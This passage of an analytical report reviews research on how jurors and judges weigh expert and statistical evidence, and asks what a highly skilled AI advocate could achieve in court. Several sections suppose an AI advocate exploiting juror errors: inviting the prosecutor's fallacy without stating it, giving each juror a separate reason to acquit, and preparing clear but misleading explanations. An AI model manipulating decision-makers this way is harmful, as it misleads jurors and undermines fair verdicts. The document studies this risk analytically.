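The idea of a control group may simply be more familiar. Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. Lawyers might also be able to teach jurors what to look for. *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015) concluded that cross-examination can do this, but Hans describes an earlier experiment in which it did not make student jurors any better at judging the quality of research.

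Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (October 2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, reported a similar gap between recognising good research and using it. People with and without doctorates read short legal cases, each with a summary of memory research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Both groups trusted a study of about 1,000 people more than one of about 10. Only those with doctorates put more trust in replications, which repeat an earlier study, and in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Neither group put more trust in preregistered studies, for which researchers publish their plan in advance so that they cannot quietly change it to suit their results.

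None of this affected how guilty participants thought the suspect was. Ignoring a study's quality can be reasonable, since even excellent research on memory in general may reveal little about one witness. But if the research is relevant at all, it should matter whether the study tested 10 people or 1,000.

### How realistic the experiments are

The experiments on flawed studies do not closely resemble a real trial. McAuliff and Duckworth's participants read 16 pages at their own speed and decided alone. Real jurors might do worse because they cannot slow a witness down, but other jurors could correct them. Kaye and colleagues list similar weaknesses in the earlier DNA research, much of which used students and short written summaries, without deliberation.

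The robbery experiment avoided most of these problems. Its participants came from a real jury pool, heard both sides cross-examine experts, and had to try to reach a unanimous verdict. But it used only one script for one case, so it cannot show how different lawyers would have changed the results.

Verdicts in mock trials have no real consequences. *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case*, a 2025 study based on a written case of domestic abuse, found an overwhelming majority for conviction and suggests that the lack of consequences may have made participants more willing to convict. In the robbery experiment, 23% of juries failed to agree, compared with an estimated 6% in real American criminal trials, probably because they felt less pressure to reach agreement. Real jurors may think harder about a difficult statistic, but effort alone probably would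 not teach them to recognise a confound.

### What an advocate could do with jurors' mistakes

None of these experiments tested an advocate who knew which mistakes particular jurors were likely to make, so their results give only indirect evidence of what such an advocate could achieve.

A prosecutor could encourage the prosecutor's fallacy without stating it. Courts object when a lawyer tells jurors that a 1% random match probability means a 99% chance of guilt. It would be harder to object to a lawyer who said, correctly, that the defendant would have a 1% chance of matching "if he were innocent", and left jurors to make the mistake themselves. Jurors might not even need to be 99% sure of guilt to convict. Kaye and colleagues compared jurors' votes with the jurors' estimates of the probability of guilt, and calculated that a juror became more likely to convict than acquit at about 76%.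 They stress that this figure is imprecise, and that the true threshold could be anywhere between 59% and 96%.

The defence could exploit the differences between jurors' doubts. In the robbery deliberations, one juror dismissed the FBI's database of about 5,000 people as "nothing", others were troubled by the 57 men who might match, and a few worried about contamination, which the defence had never argued. An advocate who could identify these worries could give each juror a separate reason to acquit. The jurors would not have to agree on the reason, and, as North warned Parliament, winning over one of them could be enough. The defence might also prefer to leave the science confusing, since jurors who understood it were more inclined to believe the defendant was guilty.

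Other jurors would not reliably correct such mistakes, because deliberation did not reduce the relevance fallacy and seems to have made the prosecutor's fallacy more common. The opposing advocate would be more likely to correct them. Kaye and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could show jurors a table of how a match changes the probability of guilt from various starting points. An AI advocate that could tell which juror was about to dismiss the DNA evidence as worthless could explain the 21 men to that juror as clearly as possible. The explanation would help the advocate's case and also bring the juror closer to the truth.

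Finding each juror's mistake would be difficult, however. Education, science courses, attitudes to science and several other characteristics together explained only about a quarter of the variation in comprehension scores. The researchers had two sets of answers about the evidence from each of 480 jurors and still could not determine which jurors had committed the prosecutor's fallacy. An advocate in court can usually only watch jurors' faces and learn a few facts about their lives. Where courts let jurors put questions to witnesses, as Arizona's do, the advocate would learn more, because a question can reveal what the juror has misunderstood.

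## Experiments on credentials, confidence and opposing experts

Jurors who can't tell a sound study from a flawed one still have to decide which expert to believe. Psychologists have theorized that these jurors rely on how an expert looks and sounds, and have tested this in mock trials by varying those cues while keeping the substance of the testimony the same. They have also tested the law's main safeguard, the other side's opportunity to respond.

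### Two routes to persuasion

By the early 1980s, two teams of psychologists had each proposed that persuasion can take either of two routes. On the central route, people weigh the content of an argument, so a good argument persuades them more than a bad one. On the peripheral route, they rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's credentials or the number of points. Valez, Neal and Kovera (2016) explain in *Juries, Witnesses, and Persuasion* that people take the central route only if they can understand the argument and are motivated to pay attention to it.

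In a 1981 experiment, participants heard a proposal that students should take comprehensive final exams. Some believed it came from a prestigious commission on higher education, others from a high-school class. The commission more easily persuaded participants with nothing at stake, while those with a personal stake ignored the source and responded to the quality of the arguments.

Jurors usually want to get the verdict right, so their ability is a bigger concern than their motivation. Hans points out that long presentations, judges' instructions and deliberation all encourage careful thought, but that jurors may rely on superficial cues when testimony confuses them.

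### Credentials and technical language

*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested this idea on 54 mock jurors from the Princeton, New Jersey, area. The jurors watched a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The company admitted that he had been exposed to them, so the only dispute was whether PCBs had caused the cancer. Each side called one professor.

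The researchers made four versions of the testimony by the worker's expert. In two, he had degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer. In the others, he had studied at obscure institutions and published much less. He spoke either plainly, describing "liver disease", or technically, using words such as "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical scripts conveyed equivalent information. The company's expert always had excellent credentials and spoke technically.

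| The worker's expert | Jurors finding for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, weaker credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, weaker credentials | 83% | 70% |

Stronger credentials helped the expert when he used technical language. When he used plain language, jurors if anything preferred the expert with weaker credentials, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

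Psychologists often cite this experiment, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Each version had only 12 to 16 jurors, who heard no cross-examination and did not deliberate. Cooper and colleagues report that the gap between 91% and 64% would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time. But the percentages imply 11 jurors out of 12 against 10 out of 16, and the same test gives about 18% for those numbers. The jurors' estimates of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer support the theory better, because the gap between 96% and 49% is much wider.

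It is also unclear whether the jurors relied on credentials because they failed to follow the testimony. On average, they answered 7.3 of 10 factual questions correctly, with no difference between the plain and technical versions. Like the jurors in the robbery experiment, they may have remembered the facts without being able to judge what the facts proved.

The eminent expert was more persuasive when he was harder to understand. Cooper and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that impressive credentials and impressive language may reinforce each other. Joan Hall, a legal scholar on the research team, said nearly the opposite in a press release from the project's funder, the US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1995), which was that the most effective expert had strong credentials and used simple language. Hall may have been referring to the project's other experiments and focus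 groups. But if the published result is right, a party with the more distinguished expert could gain by leaving the jury confused.

### Pay, confidence and clarity

The closest follow-up, *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000), came from the same laboratory and varied the expert's credentials, fee and number of court appearances across three experiments. According to Vierling's *Enhancing Credibility in the Courtroom*, the expert in the first experiment persuaded jurors unless he had both high credentials and a very large fee. In the second, jurors distrusted an expert who was highly paid and testified often. The third compared plain and technical testimony, and jurors held pay and frequent appearances against the expert only when the testimony was technical. These results support the general theory but also show that credentials can make an expert less persuasive if jurors think he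 is selling them.

Parrott, Neal and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015). They showed 136 students a five-minute video of a psychologist testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. One version of the psychologist had better credentials, more experience and a better grasp of the case. Students noticed the difference, but it hardly affected the sentences they chose or their estimates of future violence, and they found the less knowledgeable expert more likeable. Valez and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence that displays of knowledge are critical to persuasion. The experiment counts against the idea that credentials always persuade, but it does not contradict the 1996 result, since the testimony may have been simple enough to judge on its content.

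More confidence does not always make an expert more credible. In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009) had actors testify in a similar sentencing hearing with three levels of confidence. The least confident expert had a quivering voice and kept correcting himself. The moderately confident one spoke steadily and said he was "reasonably certain". The most confident one spoke loudly and fast, and said he was "certain". Mock jurors found the moderately confident expert most credible, perhaps because the most confident one seemed arrogant. The researchers changed voice, posture, speed and wording together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

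The moderate expert may not have earned this trust by admitting uncertainty. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier varied how a firearms examiner described the link between a bullet and a gun. According to CSAFE, a forensic science research centre at Iowa State University, they found that more cautious wording neither lowered nor raised the examiner's credibility. An advocate who wants to seem trustworthy may therefore gain more from imitating a careful expert's manner than from taking care over the claims themselves.

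Clear explanation can help jurors use the content of expert testimony. Valez and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Kovera and others in which a child testified about sexual abuse, either calmly or in a confused and emotional way. An expert explained that real victims are often emotional and uncertain. Jurors who heard only this general research still believed the calm child more, even when the expert repeated it. They applied the research only when the expert connected it to the facts of the case. Connecting research to the facts would presumably help jurors apply bad research too.

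Some people are also more inclined to take the central route. Psychologists measure this with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that jurors who scored high were better at seeing why a missing control group mattered.

### What happens when the other side replies

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision made federal judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. The Court expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect juries from any bad science that judges let through. Kovera, who has spent much of her career testing that assumption, concludes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that these safeguards work only sometimes.

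A reply works only if it makes jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research, not just more doubtful. Suppose 70 in 100 jurors believe an expert whose research is sound, and 70 in 100 believe one whose research is flawed. A useful reply would leave the first number near 70 and reduce the second. If a reply reduces both numbers to 40, fewer jurors believe the flawed research, but fewer believe the sound research too, and their decisions still don't depend on which they heard.

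Lora Levett and Kovera found general doubt of this kind in 2008. Their mock jurors read a criminal trial in which the defence called an expert whose research was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no reply, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the research methods directly. Both versions of the prosecution expert's testimony led to more guilty verdicts, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. Kovera explains that jurors seem to have treated the disagreement itself as a peripheral cue, concluding that both experts were hired guns or that scientists had not settled the question.

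Research on fingerprints at first seems more encouraging. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a mock robbery case. According to CSAFE's 2025 summary of the experiment, 24% voted to convict without fingerprint evidence, and 76% did after a prosecution expert matched a print to the defendant. The conviction rate was 58% when a defence expert explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong, 38% when the defence expert had examined the print and found it too poor to compare, and 32% when the defence expert said that it could not be the defendant's. Participants who considered wrongful acquittals worse than wrongful convictions gave less weight to the first two kinds of defence testimony.

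The defence clearly benefited, but the experiment does not show that jurors became better at judging fingerprints, because it did not compare a reliable match with an unreliable one. The replies might have reduced convictions just as much if the prosecution's expert had been right. Levett and Kovera's opposing expert also cancelled much of the effect of the first expert's testimony, and they could identify this as general doubt because they had included a sound version of the research. The two results are compatible, since an opposing expert can neutralise testimony whether or not it is sound.

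There is also little evidence on such replies outside fingerprint analysis. Firearms examiners have testified for more than a century, but when Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich introduced their own experiment in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (2024), they wrote that nobody had studied how jurors respond when a defence examiner reaches a different conclusion.

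The experiments on cross-examination got different results partly because they tested different flaws. Kovera and her colleagues found in 1999 that cross-examination did not help jurors notice that a study failed to measure what it was meant to. A 2019 experiment found no benefit when the flaw was an unreliable psychological test. Cross-examination did help in Austin and Kovera's 2015 experiment, where the flaw was a missing control group, which jurors find relatively easy to understand. How the critic explains the flaw also seems to matter. In another 2015 experiment, an opposing expert made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research by using a visual aid to show, step by step, what was wrong with it and why the flaw undermined the conclusion.

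Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, found a similar benefit when they adapted the PCB trial for 192 students in juries of six. One expert relied on a sound study of rats and the other on a flawed one. Lawyers questioned both about their credentials, fees and previous testimony. Half the juries also heard a lawyer question the weaker expert about his missing control group, unrealistic doses and lack of peer review. After deliberating, those jurors rated the weaker expert as less credible and the stronger one as more credible, so they had not simply become suspicious of both. In the other juries, people with a low need for cognition became slightly less accurate during deliberation, although the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

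Jurors who already favoured the stronger expert were more likely to persuade the rest of their jury if they made some points about peripheral cues, such as credentials and fees, alongside their scientific ones. Still, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported.

Even this encouraging experiment was easier for jurors than a contest between two excellent advocates would be, because nobody attacked the methods of the sound study. A capable opponent would attack them, and a skilled critic can make some feature of almost any study look like a fatal flaw. Jurors who reject an expert after hearing a valid criticism might also do so after hearing an invalid one that sounds just as good.

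When Kovera and her colleagues asked human lawyers how they would cross-examine an expert, the lawyers seldom mentioned flaws in the research design and questioned a sound study as often as a flawed one. AI advocates could do much better, and could also prepare the sort of visual explanation that helped jurors in the 2015 study. This would help a party whose opponent relies on bad science, but the same AI could prepare an equally clear but misleading explanation for the opponent.

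### When every party can sound like an expert

As with the DNA match, a cue's weight depends on how much more often it appears in good cases than in bad ones. Suppose that 80% of parties with a sound case can present a clear and thorough expert report, but only 40% of parties with a weak case can, because good experts refuse to support them. Such a report then doubles the odds that the case is sound. If AI helps 95% of each group produce one, the report no longer changes the odds.

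Fluency and the steady, moderate confidence that jurors trust most would also lose their value as cues, since an AI could coach any witness to show them. The hired-gun cue could lose its value too, because an expert's fee might fall if AI did most of the work, without the expert becoming any less partisan.

Jurors might not notice that these cues had stopped working. They would believe weak cases too readily if they kept trusting the cues, and might develop the general doubt that Levett and Kovera found if they stopped. That doubt helps whichever side gains when jurors discount both experts. In the bakery case, the owner has to prove what caused the fire, so the refrigerator manufacturer would gain, and even with a bad case it would need only an expert who seemed as good as the owner's.

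Some cues would remain hard to fake. Courts can check an expert's degree or professional record, but these are weaker evidence about the testimony if an AI wrote it. How a party obtained the expert's opinion may be more useful. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* describes a system in which an intermediary chooses and pays an expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side asked. The researchers tested it on 275 mock jurors with a video of a medical malpractice trial. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the idea, reports that using such an expert more than doubled the odds of a favourable verdict. A better AI could not bias the expert towards a client the expert did not know about. However, a rich party could commission several blinded opinions and show the jury only the one it liked, so a court would have to require it to disclose them all.

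Agreement between opponents is also hard to fake, because each side has a reason to dispute whatever it can. Kovera describes a procedure used by some Australian and Canadian courts in which the two sides' experts write a joint report before trial, without their lawyers, and testify together only about what they still dispute. Courts could also use physical tests, whose results don't depend on how well either side argues. If the fire investigators disagree about whether the compressor could overheat, an independent laboratory can run an identical one under conditions that both sides accept in advance.

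Cooper's project found that jurors did not automatically give more weight to a court-appointed expert than to one called by a party, even though neither party had chosen the court's expert. A judge might therefore need to explain to jurors why the court's expert deserves more trust.

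## Observations of real juries and of how much lawyers matter

Researchers cannot plant a flaw in a real trial to see who notices it, but they can ask presiding judges for their own opinion of the verdict, film the jury's deliberations, or reconstruct a trial from interviews and records. These studies give a more favourable picture of juries than the mock trials do. Some courts also assign lawyers to defendants in rotation, which lets researchers measure how much difference the lawyer makes.

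### What the judge would have decided

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges what verdict they would have given in criminal trials that a jury decided. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 trials, and judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. The reported figure for civil trials is the same.

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison for 318 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The judges wrote down their verdicts before they heard the jury's. The rate of agreement was 75%, close to the earlier result. In both figures, hung juries are divided equally between convictions and acquittals.

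| | Trials in the 1950s | Trials in 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. If they ignored the evidence but convicted at the same rates, they would still agree about 61% of the time. Agreement varied by place, from 89% in Phoenix to 64% in Washington.

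When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Eisenberg and colleagues think that juries require stronger proof than judges do. They had judges rate the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. When the judge rated it 4, juries convicted about half the time and judges would have convicted 65% of the time. At 5, the figures were nearly 80% and over 90%. Kalven and Zeisel also proposed that when the evidence is close, jurors feel free to act on values that the law leaves out, an explanation that Farrell and Givelber re-examined in *Liberation Reconsidered* (2010). On either account, a jury can disagree with the judge without having misunderstood anything.

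If confusion caused the disagreements, they should be more common in complex cases. Kalven and Zeisel found that they were not, and so did Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod in a field experiment on 160 civil and criminal trials, published in 1994. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judge and jury agreed in 76% of cases where the judge considered the evidence simple and 81% where the judge considered it moderately complex.

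However, judge and jury agreed in only 7 of the 13 trials that judges rated most complex. This could be chance, especially since they agreed in 13 of the 16 trials that jurors rated most complex. Still, the reassuring result comes almost entirely from fairly simple cases. Trials as difficult as the invented bakery case, with its thousands of linked calculations, would be rare in any of these samples.

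### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Suppose that each of 100 trials has one correct verdict, and that judge and jury agree in 78 of them. One of the two must be wrong in each of the other 22, so even if every shared verdict is correct, they have made 22 mistakes in 200 decisions, and their average accuracy is at most 89%. The same agreement rate is compatible with much lower accuracy. If a skilled advocate misled both of them in 30 of the 78 trials, they would still agree 78% of the time, but their average accuracy would be 59%.

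Judges and juries could plausibly make the same mistakes, since they hear the same witnesses and lawyers, and Hans notes that judges rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as other people. Kalven and Zeisel listed a difference in quality between the two lawyers as only a minor cause of disagreement between judge and jury, but a lawyer who persuaded both would not have caused a disagreement.

Researchers have also repeatedly found that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than anything else. The same difficulty arises here, because the judges or jurors who rate the evidence have already heard the lawyers. An advocate who made weak evidence look strong would raise both the rating and the chance of winning, and in the data the evidence would appear to have decided the case.

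### Filmed deliberations in Arizona

Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues filmed the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona and collected the written questions that jurors had put to witnesses during the trials. Diamond reasoned that jurors who relied on peripheral cues would ask experts very few questions, or ask mainly about their qualifications.

According to Hans, the jurors asked experts 257 questions, or about five per trial. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others about the basis for the expert's conclusions. In the filmed discussions, jurors considered credentials but also tried to work out whether the experts' testimony was accurate. Jurors who seemed to understand the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

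These jurors were deciding real disputes, and they plainly cared about the content of the testimony. It is harder to say whether they judged it well, because nobody knew the correct answers in the 50 cases. The small number of questions about credentials is also weaker evidence than it seems that credentials didn't influence them, because the party calling an expert normally presents the expert's qualifications at the start. In Cooper and colleagues' mock trial, credentials affected jurors who had understood most of the basic facts, so a juror who asks a good question about causation can still believe the answer partly because of the expert's credentials.

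### Lempert's thirteen complex trials

Richard Lempert studied the most difficult cases by looking at 13 jury trials that were complex because of their length or subject, and that scholars or journalists had already investigated in depth. They included disputes about trade secrets, junk bonds, antitrust law and polluted groundwater. Hans reports that Lempert considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible, meaning that they were close to what a judge would have decided or seemed fair and reasonable.

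Lempert mostly blamed people other than the jurors for the verdicts that were harder to defend. In the groundwater case, the jury asked the judge to explain a question on the verdict form and received a confusing answer. The jurors guessed the meaning incorrectly and gave inconsistent answers, which led to the verdict being overturned. In the asbestos trial, the jury awarded the less ill plaintiffs too much because the defence never explained that the disease varies from person to person.

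Thirteen well-known trials are not a representative sample, and "defensible" is a lenient standard. In the weed killer litigation, both sides had credible evidence, so a verdict for either would probably count as defensible.

Lempert was right that the asbestos jurors reasoned sensibly from what they heard. But this defence makes the jury's competence depend on the lawyers. One more witness would probably have corrected the mistake, and the jurors could not have known that such a witness existed. An advocate who could predict which true statements the other side would fail to qualify could cause the same kind of mistake deliberately.

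### How much difference the lawyer makes

A lawyer's effect on outcomes is difficult to measure because good lawyers can choose strong cases and rich clients can hire good lawyers. The Old Bailey records have this problem. Courts that assign lawyers by rota avoid most of it because the match between lawyer and client is then random.

In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton studied how Philadelphia assigned lawyers to murder defendants who could not afford one. From April 1993, a court clerk logged these defendants and sent every fifth one to the public defenders, who are salaried lawyers at a non-profit organisation. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. The study covers 3,157 people charged between 1994 and 2005.

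Many of these defendants changed lawyers, for instance because the public defenders had previously represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, an early hearing on the charges, only 59% of those originally assigned to the public defenders had one, compared with 16% of the others. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would have reintroduced the problem of choice, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by their original assignment and scaled up the difference to account for the changes.

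Of the defendants originally assigned a private lawyer, 26.2% received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of those assigned a public defender. Being assigned a public defender raised the share of defendants represented by one by only about 44 percentage points. Dividing the 6.7-point gap in life sentences by 0.44 gives an estimate that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 percentage points for defendants whose type of lawyer depended on the original assignment.

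After adjusting for differences between defendants and cases, Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62%, the expected time in prison by 24%, and the chance of a murder conviction by 19%. The estimate for murder convictions is the least secure, because it loses statistical significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The share of defendants convicted of at least one charge was almost the same in both groups, at about 80%.

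Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* made a similar comparison between co-defendants in San Francisco. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%, relative to court-appointed private lawyers.

Lawyers within a single system also differ in the results they get. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) used data on 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases from the public defender's office that serves Las Vegas, which assigned the cases at random. Defendants with a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those with a lawyer at the 10th percentile. Their expected sentences were 1.2 months shorter, when the average sentence was about seven months. Lawyers with ten years' experience won sentences 17% shorter than lawyers in their first year did, but the law school a lawyer had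 attended made no detectable difference. A follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), found that adding the lawyer's identity to the facts about the case and the defendant doubled the share of the variation in sentences that could be explained.

Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, found a smaller but substantial range in quality among 180 court-appointed lawyers in the Texas county that includes Austin. They examined 20,895 misdemeanour charges, 53% of which ended in dismissal. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points overall and by about 10 points for Black defendants. Unlike in Las Vegas, the better lawyers tended to have less experience. Race, experience and law school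 together explained only about 8% of the differences in quality, so a defendant could not have identified a good lawyer from a CV.

### Persuasion, preparation and bargaining

None of these results measures how much a better speaker can sway a jury. In Philadelphia, public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the public defenders were better at convincing clients to accept a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. The clients who went to trial were convicted less often, but this may be because their lawyers were good at recognising which cases to take to trial. The data cannot separate that skill from skill in the courtroom.

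Preparation probably also mattered. Private lawyers in Philadelphia received a flat fee of $2,000 for preparing a murder case and attending the first half-day of trial. In federal murder cases where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors did not seek it, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. A Philadelphia lawyer who prepared for that long would have earned less than $5 an hour. The public defenders received a salary, worked in pairs and had investigators.

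In the other studies, too, the differences lawyers made may have come at least partly from work outside the courtroom. Abrams and Yoon found signs that plea bargaining accounted for part of the difference between lawyers in Las Vegas. Mikdash and colleagues think their results reflect what lawyers do before trial, such as negotiating with prosecutors.

Research on appeals comes closer to isolating the effect of persuasion, because appeals judges hear no witnesses and the facts are mostly settled. Justice Harry Blackmun of the U.S. Supreme Court graded the oral arguments of lawyers who appeared before him, and in 2006 Timothy Johnson, Paul Wahlbeck and James Spriggs reported that his grades correlated with the Court's decisions. Other political scientists have found that lawyers with more litigation experience do better in the Supreme Court and the federal courts of appeals.

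Abrams and Yoon object that these lawyers were not assigned at random, so the better ones may have had the better cases. A judge is also likely to give an argument a higher grade if he already agrees with it. But bias could also make lawyers seem to matter less than they do. When Anderson and Heaton analyzed their own data conventionally, without using the random assignment, the estimated effect on life sentences fell from 16 percentage points to about 5. The correlation with Blackmun's grades is therefore consistent with oral argument mattering a great deal or hardly at all.

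### Why real juries look better than mock juries

Hans reviews both kinds of research and concludes that juries rarely reach a wrong verdict because they failed to understand the evidence, "to the extent that we can detect" such failures in verdicts. That qualification explains much of the conflict with the mock trials. McAuliff and Duckworth knew which of their studies contained a confound, so they could detect every juror who missed it. If a real jury misses a confound, the judge may miss it too, and the case then counts as agreement between judge and jury. Lempert could find the mistake in his reading of a trial only if somebody had exposed the flaw.

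The cases also differ. Experimenters deliberately make the verdict depend on one difficult piece of evidence and keep everything else weak, as Dann and colleagues did in the robbery trial. Most real criminal trials also depend on eyewitnesses, confessions or stolen property, which jurors can assess from ordinary experience. A jury might therefore misunderstand the DNA evidence and still convict the right person. Both sets of findings can be true, because juries can usually reach sensible verdicts but be unreliable when the verdict depends on technical evidence that nobody has explained well.

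Real jurors have advantages that most mock jurors lack. They have more time and a real decision to make, and in Arizona they could question the expert. The filmed juries also seem to have made good use of their best-informed members. These advantages should help a jury evaluate any advocate whose argument at least one juror can follow.

### Larger gaps in skill

An AI advocate could differ from its opponent in skill far more than any two lawyers in these studies did. The Las Vegas lawyers had all qualified for the same profession and worked in the same office. The difference between those at the 10th and 90th percentiles is little evidence of what an advocate much better than the best of them could do, because the effect of extra skill could level off or keep growing.

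There is some reason to think that the effect of better advocacy would level off. Better representation in Philadelphia changed what defendants were convicted of and how long they spent in prison, but not whether they were convicted of anything. Strong evidence also limits what an advocate can achieve. In the trials that Eisenberg and colleagues studied, juries acquitted in only 15 of the 113 cases where the judge rated the prosecution's evidence 6 or 7.

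Lawyers matter more in close cases. Mikdash and colleagues found that the lawyer's quality mattered mainly where the law was ambiguous, and a much better advocate might find ambiguity in cases that now look clear. A rough estimate of the possible effect comes from the study by Eisenberg and colleagues, in which juries convicted about 30 percentage points more often when the judge rated the strength of the evidence 5 rather than 4. If an advocate could make the evidence in a middling case seem one point stronger, and jurors responded as they do to evidence that really is stronger, the effect would be larger than any difference found between lawyers in Las Vegas or Austin.

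AI could spread preparation more easily than any other part of a lawyer's advantage. A lawyer on a $2,000 fee cannot spend 436 hours on a case, but an AI could read the whole file for very little money. If poor defendants could use such an AI, the gap that Anderson and Heaton measured might shrink, and juries would hear better-investigated cases. Once both sides were thoroughly prepared, more of any remaining advantage would come from persuasion, which these natural experiments hardly measure.

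Human lawyers can also usually understand and answer each other's arguments, even when one is much better than the other. The asbestos defendants could have corrected the plaintiffs' account by calling an ordinary medical expert. A human lawyer facing a superhuman advocate might not recognise what was misleading in its case, or might be unable to explain it to the jury.

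## Tests of judges and the screening of expert evidence

In an American court, a lawyer who cannot answer a misleading expert in front of the jury may still persuade the judge to exclude the expert's testimony. This protects jurors only if judges can recognise bad science themselves.

### How a judge screens an expert

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, accused of murder, wanted to call an expert who had examined him with an early lie detector based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court ruled the testimony inadmissible because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. The Frye test requires little scientific judgement, since the judge only has to find out what specialists think. But it can exclude sound new science and admit a poor method that only its own practitioners endorse. New York and several other states still use it.

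*Daubert* replaced the *Frye* test in the federal courts in 1993. Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is reliable and relevant. It suggested four things to consider: whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it.

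The Supreme Court developed the rule in two later decisions. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, the chemicals in Cooper and colleagues' mock trial. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given enormous doses. The trial judge excluded the experts, and the Supreme Court held that appeals courts must uphold such rulings unless the judge abused their discretion. It added that a judge may reject an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an engineer had concluded that a burst tyre was defective, mainly by looking at it and feeling it. The Court extended gatekeeping from scientists to every kind of expert.

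Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that an expert's testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Many courts had left doubts on these points for the jury to consider when deciding how much weight to give the expert, so a 2023 amendment made explicit that the party calling the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. Furman (2026) gives this history in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, on behalf of the panel that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

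In the bakery case, the manufacturer could ask the judge to exclude the owner's fire investigator. The judge would want to know whether anyone had tested investigators on burn marks from fires with known causes, and how often they were wrong. If the judge excluded the investigator and the owner had no other evidence of the cause, the case would probably end without a trial.

### What the screening leaves out

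Rule 702 applies to witnesses and their methods, but no similar test applies to an advocate's closing speech, questions to witnesses or choice of what to leave out. According to a draft note on faked evidence in Furman, judges have inherent authority over arguments that lack any foundation in the evidence. In its example, a federal court in New York set aside a defence verdict because the defence lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". But that authority would not stop a prosecutor from stating a correct random match probability in words that invite the prosecutor's fallacy.

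Courts also tolerate some use of AI by experts. The *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) reprints a discussion of two cases. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, an engineer concluded that a wood-splitting tool was badly designed, then asked ChatGPT to confirm it. The judge saw little risk in this and admitted the testimony, because the opinion came from the engineer's own analysis and experience. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge excluded an expert's declaration because it contained citations that an AI tool had invented. Both rulings make sense, but neither would prevent an AI from working out the most persuasive way to present an honest expert's opinion.

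The screening is itself adversarial. Each side briefs the judge on whether the expert's methods are reliable, so a superhuman advocate could influence the judge before addressing a jury. Under *Joiner*, an appeals court would then defer to the judge's ruling unless it was plainly unreasonable.

### Whether judges can recognise bad science

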